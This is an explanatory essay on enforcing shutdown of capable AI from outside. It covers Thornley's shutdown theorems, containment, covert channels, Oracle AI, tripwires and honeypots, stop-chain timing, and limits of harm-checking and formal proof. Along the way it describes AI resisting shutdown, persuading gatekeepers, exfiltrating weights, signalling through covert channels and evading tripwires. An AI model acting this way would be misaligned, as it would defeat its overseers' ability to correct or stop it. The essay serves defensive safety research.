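# Shutting down highly capable AI from outside: containment, tripwires and off-switches that do not need its cooperation

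## What it means to enforce shutdown from outside

Shutting down an AI system means ending the computation that runs it. Usually an operator can do this easily by closing a program or cutting the power to a server. External shutdown is harder because it has to work whether or not the system cooperates. The people responsible can rely only on things that don't depend on the system's motives, such as barriers around it, automatic triggers, monitors, and their own control over chips, networks and electricity. In the mathematical model of *Human Control* (2023), shutdown covers the system and any subagents, which are other AI processes that work on its behalf. The model treats the system's decision to obey as a separate variable from the shutdown itself.

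For most software, the difference between external and cooperative shutdown hardly matters. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero does not know that people could switch it off and cannot prevent them, so whether it stops depends only on what they want. He contrasts it with an imagined agent called Robot, which pursues some goal, knows that people could shut it down, and can interfere with their ability to do so, perhaps by disabling its off-switch. Whether Robot stops depends partly on what Robot wants. ("Know" and "want" are shorthand for behaviour here, since Thornley needs only an agent that acts as if it knew and wanted these things.) External shutdown is an attempt to put Robot back in MuZero's position. A capable system will probably know that people can switch it off, so external shutdown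 depends entirely on the system being unable to prevent them.

### Why a system might resist

Robot would have a reason to interfere, the argument goes, because an agent with a task to finish usually does better at it if it is still running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name instrumental convergence to the general pattern, in which some intermediate aims, including self-preservation, raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals. The argument does not depend on fear or malice. Experimenters have since produced resistance to shutdown in some current models under laboratory conditions, though researchers dispute how far those results generalize.

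Thornley turns the intuition into the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He then proves three theorems about why these requirements tend to conflict.

The first theorem concerns a single moment of choice. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to bring the pressing about. Suppose that leaving it alone means a 50% chance of shutdown and that interference cuts this to 10%. An agent that prefers the future in which it keeps running will take a 90% chance of that future over a 50% chance, so it interferes. An agent that prefers the future in which it has stopped will try to get someone to press the button. Thornley's proof needs six conditions:

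- the agent's ranking of two options does not change with what else is on offer;
- its rankings are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C);
- it thinks at least one step ahead;
- it prefers better odds of whatever it prefers;
- it is indifferent to shifts of probability between prospects that it ranks equally;
- it does not mind, for its own sake, having tampered with the button.

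Most of these look like the minimum an agent needs to act sensibly, and an agent that could not think one step ahead would be of little use.

The second theorem makes it look difficult to escape the problem with an agent that has no preference about the button. Thornley adds the condition of completeness, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or ranks them equally. He imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts, and which can have a short or long life and discover between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the lives are the same length. Suppose it ranks a short life with three facts equally with a long life with three. It must then prefer a long life with four facts to that short life, and prefer that short life to a long life with two. Each short life can therefore rank equally with at most one long life.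 Of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one, the agent can be neutral about six at most. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other, so it cares how long it runs.

Tampering with a shutdown button takes time and resources, but Thornley's third theorem shows that whether this deters an agent depends on how patient the agent is. Any useful fact-finding agent should be willing to forgo 50 facts now for 101 facts a moment later. If a shutdown is due in that next moment, the same willingness leads it to give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and collect the 101. People want patient agents for any long piece of work, but more patient agents would give up more to prevent shutdown.

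Developers could train the agent to dislike tampering, which would violate the last of the six conditions. Such training aims at what researchers call corrigibility, a readiness to accept correction and shutdown without resisting. Thornley sees two problems with this plan. The agent may learn to avoid only the forms of interference its trainers thought of, and interference takes many forms, including threats, misleading arguments, decoy buttons and help from other agents. The aversion may also be too weak, so that it holds throughout training but fails when the agent gets an unusually good opportunity to tamper. Nobody yet understands these systems well enough to rule out either problem. Thornley examines each condition and finds none that developers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and whose violation would clearly help. He is hopeful about giving up completeness, so that the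 agent has no preference between lives of different lengths, and researchers have since trained small agents along these lines in simple grid worlds.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorems describe an agent that nobody has asked to stop. An agent's preferences may change once somebody makes a request. For example, his dog would rather eat something off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request also carries information. If people urgently want a system off, continuing to run probably leads to a bad outcome, and an agent that cares about the outcome should take that into account. Thorstad makes a similar objection to instrumental convergence. An agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and an aim that serves one goal need not serve the whole set. An existential catastrophe would also defeat many of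 the goals an agent might have. The conclusion that AI systems would resist shutdown in the catastrophic case needs further premises about what those goals are and how much each weighs, and Thorstad thinks nobody has adequately defended them.

This is a strong objection to the claim that capable systems *will* resist shutdown, but it gives much less support to someone who has to promise that they will not. An agent that respects emphatic requests would stop, but whether a particular model is such an agent depends on its motives, so the promise would be only as reliable as our judgment of those motives. Thornley also limits how confident anyone can be that an agent will leave its button alone. That confidence can't exceed their confidence that the agent violates at least one of his conditions.

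Some researchers look for a way to stop an AI that does not depend on the AI's motives. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) applies this idea to regulation. Where nobody can assure a stop from inside the agent, he argues, it must rest on controls that the agent cannot "alter, disable, or circumvent". Such controls are meant to support a shutdown guarantee, which is a claim that a stop will succeed for a given system, up to a given level of capability, within a given time and with a given probability. "The operators can halt this model, on these machines, within five minutes, in 999 cases out of 1,000" includes every condition except how capable the model may become before the claim lapses, while "We can always pull the plug" includes none.

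### Limiting what a system can do

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished capability control, which restricts what an AI system can do, from motivation selection, which tries to shape what it wants. The EA Forum entry on capability control lists four methods from the book. Boxing confines the system to an environment where it can do no harm, stunting limits its internal abilities, and tripwires detect attempted transgressions and react to them. Incentive methods give the system strong reasons to behave.

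External shutdown is narrower than this because it excludes incentives. Incentives work only on a system that responds to them, so they depend on its motives, and a guarantee meant to hold whatever the system wants cannot rely on them. Bostrom saw capability control as a supplement to getting the motives right. According to a summary of his chapter by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he also held that people must have either kind of method in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards they may be unable to constrain it.

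Three terms need fixing before the mechanisms come into view:

- *Containment* means limiting what a system can reach, observe and change, its own off-switch included. It is the broader, present-day form of boxing.
- A *tripwire* is a condition fixed in advance whose detection triggers a stop. In the short definition by plex and Dakara, in *Tripwire*, it detects signs of misalignment, which is to say of goals at odds with what people intended, and shuts the system down automatically. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses the word for a threshold of capability instead. One example would be a model that can walk an amateur through a task as difficult as producing a weapon of mass destruction. A running system sets off the first sort by its behaviour, and a test result sets off the other.
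- A *control protocol* is a rule for using a model that its operators do not trust. Other models, software or people check or limit what it does. Such a protocol lets work go on under suspicion, whereas a shutdown ends the work.

Outside controls can act on a language model because the model on its own produces only output. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email only emits a request, and an ordinary program with access to the account does the sending. People can stop that program by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. This holds as long as the model has not used its permissions to gain control of that program or another one elsewhere. Much of the difficulty of external shutdown is in preventing the model from doing so.

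### Halting, withdrawing and deleting

People use "shutdown" for at least three different acts, and a guarantee about one of them says little about the others.

Halting a process ends a running computation but leaves the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, on a disk. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can start the model again.

A developer can withdraw a model from every customer and still run it on its own machines. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order. The withdrawal shut the models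 down for customers, but it would not have limited what the models themselves might do on Anthropic's machines.

Deleting the weights is the most final of the three, and perhaps the most misleading, because a process that has already loaded the weights into memory can keep running and copies on other machines survive. Deletion also destroys evidence about what went wrong. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require large developers to have separate capabilities to stop inference (running a trained model to produce output), to end or suspend users' access, and to shut the technology down. It would also require a developer under an emergency order to preserve the weights.

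### Stopping in a safe state

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems to a halt "in a safe state". Perez compares two older machines that show what this involves.

An escalator can stop at once because the hazard is visible, anyone may press the button, and a stopped escalator is ordinarily harmless. An abrupt halt can still throw riders off their feet. For non-emergency stops, the Washington transit authority's escalators used a "glide stop" that slowed the steps over a distance of up to 60 inches.

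Suddenly cutting power to a chemical plant may cause a runaway reaction or release a cloud of toxic gas, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check. Operators therefore shut the plant down in an order that its engineers worked out in advance, through several layers of protection: a person's response to an alarm, then an automatic shutdown, then relief valves and physical barriers. The automatic layer consists of sensors, logic and valves that move the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Engineers commonly design it so that a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards that state. This layer can still fail in unexpected ways. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the safety controllers themselves. They found it only because it had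 accidentally shut the plant down.

A chatbot in the middle of an answer resembles the escalator, because if the operator cuts it off, the user loses only a paragraph. An AI agent, a system that acts through tools such as payment accounts or industrial controls, can be much closer to the plant. It leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and Perez notes that a clean stop has to close each of them. He also imagines a misaligned agent that controls a country's energy allocation and diverts power to its own computation, which shuts down the desalination plants. After the agent is halted, the plants take days to return to service, and the population has no other water supply in the meantime.

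A guarantee therefore has to specify what state the stop should leave behind. An orderly shutdown takes longer than cutting a cable, and the system may keep acting during the shutdown. If operators suspect the system of working against them, an abrupt halt that does some damage may be the better choice. They need to decide this beforehand, because they won't have time to work it out in an emergency.

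### The stop chain and its time condition

Whatever the mechanism, a successful stop takes five steps, which together form the stop chain:

1. Notice the danger.
2. Decide to stop.
3. Cut off the computation.
4. Cover every copy.
5. Prevent a restart.

The steps are in series, so a failure at any one can defeat the stop. If each step independently succeeded 99% of the time, all of them would succeed only about 95% of the time. The steps also differ greatly in difficulty. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He called doing the same on a global scale almost impossible. Much of that difference comes from the fourth step, because a system may already run in many places, or a copy of its weights may have reached machines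 that its developer does not control (exfiltration).

The chain also has to beat the clock. Start measuring when the dangerous behaviour begins. The stop prevents the harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to serious harm,

where the time to act includes the reaching of every copy and any orderly sequence that a safe state requires. The restart has to stay blocked for as long as the danger lasts.

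In an invented case, monitors need 10 minutes to notice a problem, staff need 30 minutes to reach someone with authority and agree on a stop, and the cut-off takes 5 minutes. If serious harm arrives after 20 minutes, the stop comes 25 minutes too late, even though every part of it worked as designed. An instant cut-off alone would only reduce the total from 45 minutes to 40, and instant detection alone would reduce it to 35. If detection and cut-off times stay the same, the decision has to take less than 5 minutes. A rule fixed in advance that makes the decision automatically in 1 minute would bring the total down to 16 minutes, stopping the system 4 minutes before the harm.

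That 4-minute margin is easily lost. If detection takes 15 minutes instead of 10, the total is 21 minutes and the stop fails again. The times in a real system vary, and so does the time to harm, which nobody knows beforehand, so a guarantee needs a probability. The average response time would tell the reader very little, because the slow cases are the ones that matter.

Even when a machine is simple to stop, the outcome can depend mostly on whether someone decides to stop it. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button beside them, though the danger was in plain view and the button needed only one push. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the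 man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes.

Automating the decision removes this delay, but an automatic trigger will sometimes fire when nothing is wrong. If the system runs something that people depend on, a false stop does harm too. How low to set the threshold depends on whether a false stop or a missed one would do more harm, and operators who have had several false stops will be tempted to raise it.

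The other side of the inequality can change too. Perez observes that the physics of braking sets the time a train needs to stop, and that no rule can shorten it. A regulator can still impose a speed limit or a minimum distance between trains so that they can stop in time. Similarly, restricting what an AI system can do per minute, or what it can do without approval, delays serious harm. For some tasks this is the only option. One of the failures Perez describes involves a financial agent that liquidates positions faster than its owner can read the confirmations. The trades have gone through by the time anyone notices, so the protection would have had to be a limit, set in advance, on how much the agent could sell.

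## Containing the system and keeping the switch out of its reach

A working power switch can still fail to stop an AI system if the system has taken over the software that carries out the stop, persuaded the operator not to press the switch, or started a copy of itself on another machine. A shutdown guarantee therefore depends mostly on the barrier around the system.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, describe how a system could break through that barrier without being hostile. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) They imagine a capable system that seeks only a high score in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them skip levels and even run their own code. To the system, a bug is as much a part of the world as jumping is, and using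 one might raise its score enormously. Bugs in the computer that runs the game, if there are any, might raise the score again. By then the system would be running its own code on a server and would have been rewarded twice for breaking out.

Developers want to test whether a system behaves this way, but the test itself gives the system a chance to break out, so they need a secure container before they know whether the system requires one. Container design is already a practical problem, because in 2026 AI agents escaped from test environments that developers had meant to seal.

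### What the system may read

Information about a barrier helps a system get past it. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy treat as sensitive any manuals for the system's hardware and software, books on cybersecurity, psychology and salesmanship, and personal details of the researchers. Secrecy has a better chance of working here than in most security problems, because the developers choose everything that the system learns from. Security engineers usually distrust secrecy as a defence because attackers can study a finished product for as long as they like.

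That advantage has shrunk since 2017. Developers now train language models on an enormous range of public text, including material on persuasion and computer security. They can still withhold local facts, such as passwords, the network's layout, the names of the people on duty and the conditions that set off the tripwires. Even these may leak. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a short paper on question-answering systems, a very capable system could infer a great deal from the questions people ask it, and people cannot calculate how much they have given away.

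Nobody knows how little information would be enough. Babcock and colleagues contrast two views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has speculated that a superintelligent system could work out much of how the world works from very little data, while Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that it would need to observe a great deal over time. Withholding information also makes safety work harder, because a developer who wants to teach a system what people value has to show it what people are like, and the same material would help it manipulate people.

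Operators can also limit what a system remembers by returning it to the same starting state after each task. It then can't use its own memory to carry a half-finished plan from one task to the next. This is awkward for long projects, where the user wants the system to remember earlier work.

### What it may send

*A Note on the Confinement Problem*, by the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973), described the basic difficulty long before there were capable AI systems to contain. Lampson imagined a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote. The customer can tell from wrong answers that the program is doing its job badly, but there will usually be no sign if it secretly passes the data to the program's owner. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it can't pass anything on.

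Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. A program can leave data in storage that an outsider later reads. It can use a legitimate channel, such as by encoding a message in the amount it bills for its services. It can also use a covert channel, one that nobody designed to carry information. For example, a program can vary how hard it works, which changes the speed of the whole computer, and another program can observe the changes. A patient sender and receiver can get a message through however slight the effect is.

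Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson called it "quite impractical", because almost any useful program relies on other programs. He proposed instead that a confined program may call another only if that one is trusted or also confined. The operating system then has to be trustworthy, so its designers must list and block every channel. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify them all in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply concluded that designers can close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seems to slow the computer down unreasonably.

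Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate, which can protect large secrets but does almost nothing for small ones. If engineers limit a covert channel to 1,000 bits per second, a system would need about 250 years to send out a terabyte of its own weights, but less than a fifth of a second to send a 20-character password.

An AI system's legitimate channel to the outside world is its output. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, study an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper, gives two reasons to pursue such a system even if it might talk its way out. The first is that a physical box closes off every escape route except persuasion, which is already worth achieving. The second is that people with opposed values could agree on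 what a safe Oracle is, since they would all want it to stay in the box and answer accurately, but would disagree about what a system free to act should do.

Operators can restrict the Oracle's output to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each answer then carries at most about 1.6 bits, so a thousand answers carry roughly as much as 200 characters of text. An Oracle that may give a probability to three significant figures can convey about ten bits per answer, six times as much. The narrower channel makes it much slower to build up a persuasive message or smuggle out instructions. The answers can still be false, however, and a series of misleading ones could push people's decisions in a direction that suits the system.

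The companion paper suggests checking a random sample of the answers. People would ask only questions they could solve themselves given enough time, and would choose the sample after receiving the answers, because a system that could predict the check might answer those questions honestly and lie elsewhere. If a thousand randomly chosen answers all prove correct, people can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the rest are wrong. That is excellent for ordinary errors, but if one answer in 10,000 is a trap, a check of a thousand has roughly a 90% chance of missing every trap.

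### Which tools it gets

Software engineers already have a rule that an untrusted program should get only the access its task requires. They can enforce it at several levels. A memory-safe programming language keeps a program away from memory that isn't its own. A sandbox in the operating system blocks requests for files and services outside a fixed list. A virtual machine runs the program on a simulated computer inside a real one, and an air gap leaves the computer with no network connection.

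All of these have weaknesses. For the 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public vulnerability database and found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had critical flaws discovered in the previous two years. Graphics processors, which do most of the computing for AI models, add to the risk because their driver software is complicated and needs deep access to the machine. An air gap does not protect test results, monitors or hardware from tampering. Well-meaning developers may also reconnect a machine to get around a technical problem.

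The guidelines recommend several layers of different kinds, so that a bug in one does not compromise the others, with detectors that warn the operators when the system gets through a layer. This helps satisfy the inequality between response time and harm, because a good inner layer allows early detection and the outer layers delay the harm, giving the operators more time to respond.

Sealed layers suit tests better than working agents, which usually need something from outside. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes large markets in which AI agents trade services. It proposes separating these markets from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through vetted gateways instead of browsing the web, and people would check their code, payments and messages before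 these affected real systems. A gateway is also a convenient place for an off-switch, because closing it can cut an agent off from the outside world even while the agent's process keeps running. This works fully only if all of the agent's traffic passes through the gateway.

### Who may talk to it

Even a perfectly sealed AI has to show its output to somebody, who may then let it out. Yudkowsky tested this informally by playing a confined AI while volunteers played gatekeepers, who would earn $10 for keeping him in. He persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five attempts, using only argument, and Babcock and colleagues report that others have replicated the result. Three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the gatekeepers knew that nothing dangerous would get out. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the assumption that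 a person who has agreed to refuse will keep refusing.

A more capable system could offer far more than Yudkowsky could. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that even well-intentioned people could be swayed, because the system can promise an end to war, hunger or disease. It may also be easier for the system to use someone who doesn't understand the significance of plugging in a cable than to persuade the person in charge. Only a few people need direct contact with a system under test, so Babcock and colleagues propose screening and training them carefully, though those people would still be exposed to whatever trickery it is capable of. Babcock and colleagues also consider the possibility that an employee deliberately releases the system out of conviction. Even an alarm might need to leave out some details of what the system did, in case they contain a message to whoever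 reads them.

The person who controls the off-switch should therefore not converse with the system. The system can't argue an operator out of responding to a tripwire if the operator sees only that it has fired. But that operator also has little information for recognising a false alarm, and will stop some systems that were behaving well.

### Where the tripwires and the off-switch sit

Babcock and colleagues ask six things of a container for a system of unknown intelligence. It should:

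- block every input and output channel that the developers did not intend;
- protect logs and debugging information, so that programmers see what the system actually computed;
- support tripwires that the system can neither remove nor examine in detail;
- produce the same result when developers repeat a run on the same inputs;
- let them restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards;
- keep simultaneous experiments from passing information to one another.

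No software available at the time met all six. Only the first is about containing the system. The others are about whether people can trust what they observe and whether a shutdown will last. For example, a system that can write to a machine's firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine, may be running again as soon as someone turns the power back on.

Tripwires must be isolated from the AI, even inside the container. If a tripwire is part of the AI's own program, an AI that can rewrite the program can remove the tripwire, and one that can read the program can learn what triggers it. The 2017 guidelines therefore propose running the AI as a low-privilege process on each machine, alongside a high-privilege enforcer that can inspect and halt it. The AI can neither change the enforcer nor look inside it. A large model runs across many machines at once, so each machine needs an enforcer,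 and existing sandboxing tools were not designed for this.

The off-switch should likewise sit outside everything the system can write to, on a line that carries none of the system's traffic. It also helps if the switch is crude. The companion paper on Oracles imagines a system that can hack an advanced electronic lock through the lock's blinking light but can't kick down a wall because it has no limbs. A simple mechanical breaker offers less to exploit than a management program with many features, although operators of large data centres find the program much more convenient.

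Babcock and colleagues see containment as a temporary measure that lets developers safely test and correct a system until it no longer needs to be contained.

### One task at three levels of access

Imagine a hospital schedules operations with software made up of 4,096 files, and a mistake in one of them is causing double bookings. The hospital wants an AI system to find and correct the mistake.

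At the strictest level, staff put a copy of the files on a sealed machine and let the system answer only yes or no. A well-chosen question halves the number of suspect files, so 12 answers identify the right one. Staff then have to find the faulty line, correct it and test the fix, which may take days. Because only 12 bits have left the machine, cutting the power effectively stops the system.

The hospital could instead give the system a virtual machine with invented patient records and no network connection, where it can run the software and test repairs. The system might then produce a 200-line correction, which a programmer reads and installs. This setup lets the system send out thousands of characters, which may hide a weakness that the programmer misses. Shutting down the virtual machine stops the system but leaves the correction in the hospital's software, so staff also need a way to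 remove it.

If the AI had a password to the live scheduling system and access to the internet, it could fix the fault in minutes, at night, and watch for the next one. To stop the AI, staff would have to revoke the password, check every change it had made, and look for anything it had started on other machines, all while keeping the operating theatres running.

A hospital with patients waiting will be drawn to the third arrangement, and developers are under similar pressure. Babcock and colleagues classify containment by how burdensome it is. Light measures, such as virtual machines and firewalls, are about as much trouble as adopting another software library. Medium measures involve noticeable compromises, and heavy ones, such as restricting the system to yes-or-no answers, severely limit its usefulness. They doubt that light containment would suffice for systems that can improve themselves,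 but expect developers in a race to reject heavy containment because it would leave them behind. A researcher may also break part of a container that is too annoying in order to get work done.

### Why no program can recognise all harm

The ideal barrier would avoid this trade-off by allowing everything harmless and blocking everything harmful. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that nobody can build it, because it would have to solve a problem that no program can solve.

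In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can examine every possible program, together with its input, and always answer correctly whether it will eventually halt or run forever. Suppose that such a program existed. Someone could then write a contrary program that asks it "Will I halt?" and does the opposite, running forever if the answer is yes and halting if it is no. Either answer is wrong, so the general halting-checker can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a general harm-checker would give us one:

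1. Suppose someone has written a program called Harm. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running that program on that input will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I whose halting is in question. T only computes, cut off from the outside world, so it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, carries out an action that certainly harms people.
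4. If T halts, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful action. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there.
5. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T halts, and Harm's verdict on HaltHarm answers the question about T.
6. T and I could have been anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

Nobody has to run HaltHarm for the proof to work, since Harm only needs to examine it.

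Alfonseca and colleagues define a machine as containable if some strategy prevents it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program that any computer can run, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Under this definition and assumption, a perfect containment strategy would need the perfect harm-checker. Rice's theorem, a more general result, rules out a perfect checker for any question about what programs do, so long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to the question of whether a machine is superintelligent.

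### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns a checker that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong. Engineers can give up any of these requirements.

The simplest reply is that real computers have finite memories. A machine with *M* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*M*</sup> possible states, so a program that has run for more steps than that without halting must have repeated a state and will run forever. Halting is therefore decidable on such a machine, but there are so many possible states that this is almost useless in practice. For a memory of one million bits, tiny by present standards, the number of states has more than 300,000 digits. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, add that the checker would need a much larger computer than the one it checks, and that checking the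 checker would require a still larger one.

A time limit does more, because although no general method can decide whether a program will ever reach its harmful instruction, running it in isolation for a million steps shows whether it does so within that limit. Melo and colleagues note that developers already cut a language model's answer off after a fixed number of steps. The protection disappears if someone puts the model in a loop, as happens in an agent, because each answer is finite but the loop may go on forever. They would restore it with a counter that covers the whole system and brings it to a final state. They also suggest a growing penalty for running time, but this would work through the system's motives, so unlike a counter in the enforcer, it can't be part of an external guarantee.

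Engineers can also restrict the design. Melo and colleagues accept that no method can check an arbitrary AI, so they propose building systems only from parts and operations with proven properties, in ways that preserve those properties. If a model has a fixed-size input and always halts, one could in principle test every possible input, but an input of 100 characters has 2<sup>800</sup> possible values, far too many to test in practice. Their more practical design adds a filter that tests each of the model's outputs against a formal standard and replaces any that fail with a default known to pass. This guarantees that every output meets the standard, but not that the standard captures what people care about, or that a long series of individually acceptable outputs is harmless as a whole.

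Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated restricted designs and rejected them. They point out that formal methods work for tightly limited programs, such as those that schedule trains, but people want superintelligent machines to tackle epidemics, poverty and climate change, which don't fit within such limits. This argument is about usefulness and isn't backed by a theorem. A sufficiently limited machine can be safe, and the dispute is over how much people would lose by insisting on one.

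A checker can also leave hard cases undecided. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) explains that every program that attempts the halting problem fails on infinitely many cases, but that it can fail by giving no definite answer and can still be right about other cases. A harm-checker could therefore approve only the programs it can show to be harmless and reject the rest. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would reject some harmless ones. A checker that rejected everything would be perfectly safe but useless, so a checker's value depends on how much useful work it approves.

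Alfonseca and colleagues prefer to describe the practical outcome as an error rate that engineers can make very small but never zero. They observe that people already run billions of programs without proof that any of them is harmless, and that this has gone well enough. They doubt that the comparison extends to superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, because a low error rate on ordinary programs is weak evidence of safety when a system can search for the rare program that the checker gets wrong.

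For shutdown, the most important reply is that an operator can stop a system without determining whether it will cause harm. An operator can cut the power to HaltHarm without knowing whether T would ever have finished. A rule that halts a system at six o'clock every evening, whatever it is doing, also requires no prediction. The theorem has no bearing on whether such a switch works, but it does apply to any tripwire claimed to foresee every harmful act and never fire without cause.

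### Proving that a system is safe

If a checker may reject whatever it can't clear, it makes sense to have the other side supply the evidence. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) builds a programme on this idea. A proof may be extremely hard to find, but a simple, reliable program can check it step by step with little computation. If every step is valid, the conclusion follows from the premises, even if a hostile superintelligence wrote the proof.

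Their basic component is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. It comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Provably compliant hardware would run only code with such a proof. A "provable contract" would extend the check to physical actions, so that a drone or a DNA synthesiser would operate only after secure hardware had verified that the action met the rules. Further contracts would govern how people could change the rules, for example by a vote.

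People would write the code's specification with help from AI, and AI systems would discover the algorithms, write the programs and find the proofs. People have done such work by hand for small systems such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, but formally proving its properties took what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort". They expected AI to make the work fast and routine, and that expectation has held up well for finding proofs.

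Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify easily, so they would use a network to discover an algorithm and then extract that algorithm as ordinary code. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the same approach, describes an automated tool that analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same. The researchers then proved the program correct for all numbers, including those outside the training data. Addition is far simpler than what a modern language model can do. Until someone extracts those abilities too, the proposal would require developers to give up the kind of system they build now. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a critic, argues that verified software offered in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

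The main objection, made in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which is very hard to obtain. One proposal would let a DNA synthesiser run only with a proof that its product is safe, but someone would first have to define formally what makes a molecule dangerous to a human body. The critic in *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and says that the function of something like 40% of human RNA is unknown. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), says that a proof based on today's physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories.

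Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. But such a proof applies to a model of the machine, and the physical machine may not match the model. For example, researchers have shown that a program can corrupt memory it has no permission to access by causing a hardware fault. A valid proof that assumed faultless memory would not rule this out.

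This is more damaging when the property to be proved concerns the world outside the machine. Proving that a system will never harm anyone requires a model of people, societies and everything that could happen to them. A model of one kind of computer is enough to prove that, when the stop signal arrives, the enforcer halts the AI process within a thousandth of a second, and that no instruction available to that process can change the enforcer. Engineers have already proved similar properties of small operating systems, and this second proof is more useful to someone who has to guarantee a stop. That person would still have to test the hardware against the model and add protection for cases where the two differ.

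They would also have to check how people use the proven part. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years. A proof that the missiles could not launch without the right code would not have helped.

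## Choosing tripwires that trigger a stop

A tripwire supplies the signal for an enforcer that can halt an AI process in a thousandth of a second. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary, describes Bostrom's tripwires as tests that operators run on a system without its knowledge. The tests can examine its behaviour, its abilities or the content of its thinking. The choice affects which dangers the operators catch and how much time they have left to stop them.

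### Actions, abilities and internal signs

A tripwire on behaviour fires when the system does something its operators have prohibited, such as opening a connection to a machine outside its container. The operators do not need to know why the system did it, so the tripwire works on a confused system as well as a hostile one. However, it misses harm done entirely through permitted actions, such as a financial agent ruining its owner with authorised trades. It also fires only after the system has acted.

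Alarms on the container's inner layers recover some of that time. Babcock and colleagues add that shutting the system down after a failed attempt to break out stops it from keeping its progress. They also suggest fake escape routes, or honeypots. A honeypot might be a file of invented passwords. Opening it does no damage, and false alarms should be rare because no honest task requires it.

Other tripwires respond to how a program runs. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, points out that a confined system that built a model of itself would more than double its use of computing power. An operator could see this increase on a meter without understanding the system's thinking, as long as its normal use was fairly steady.

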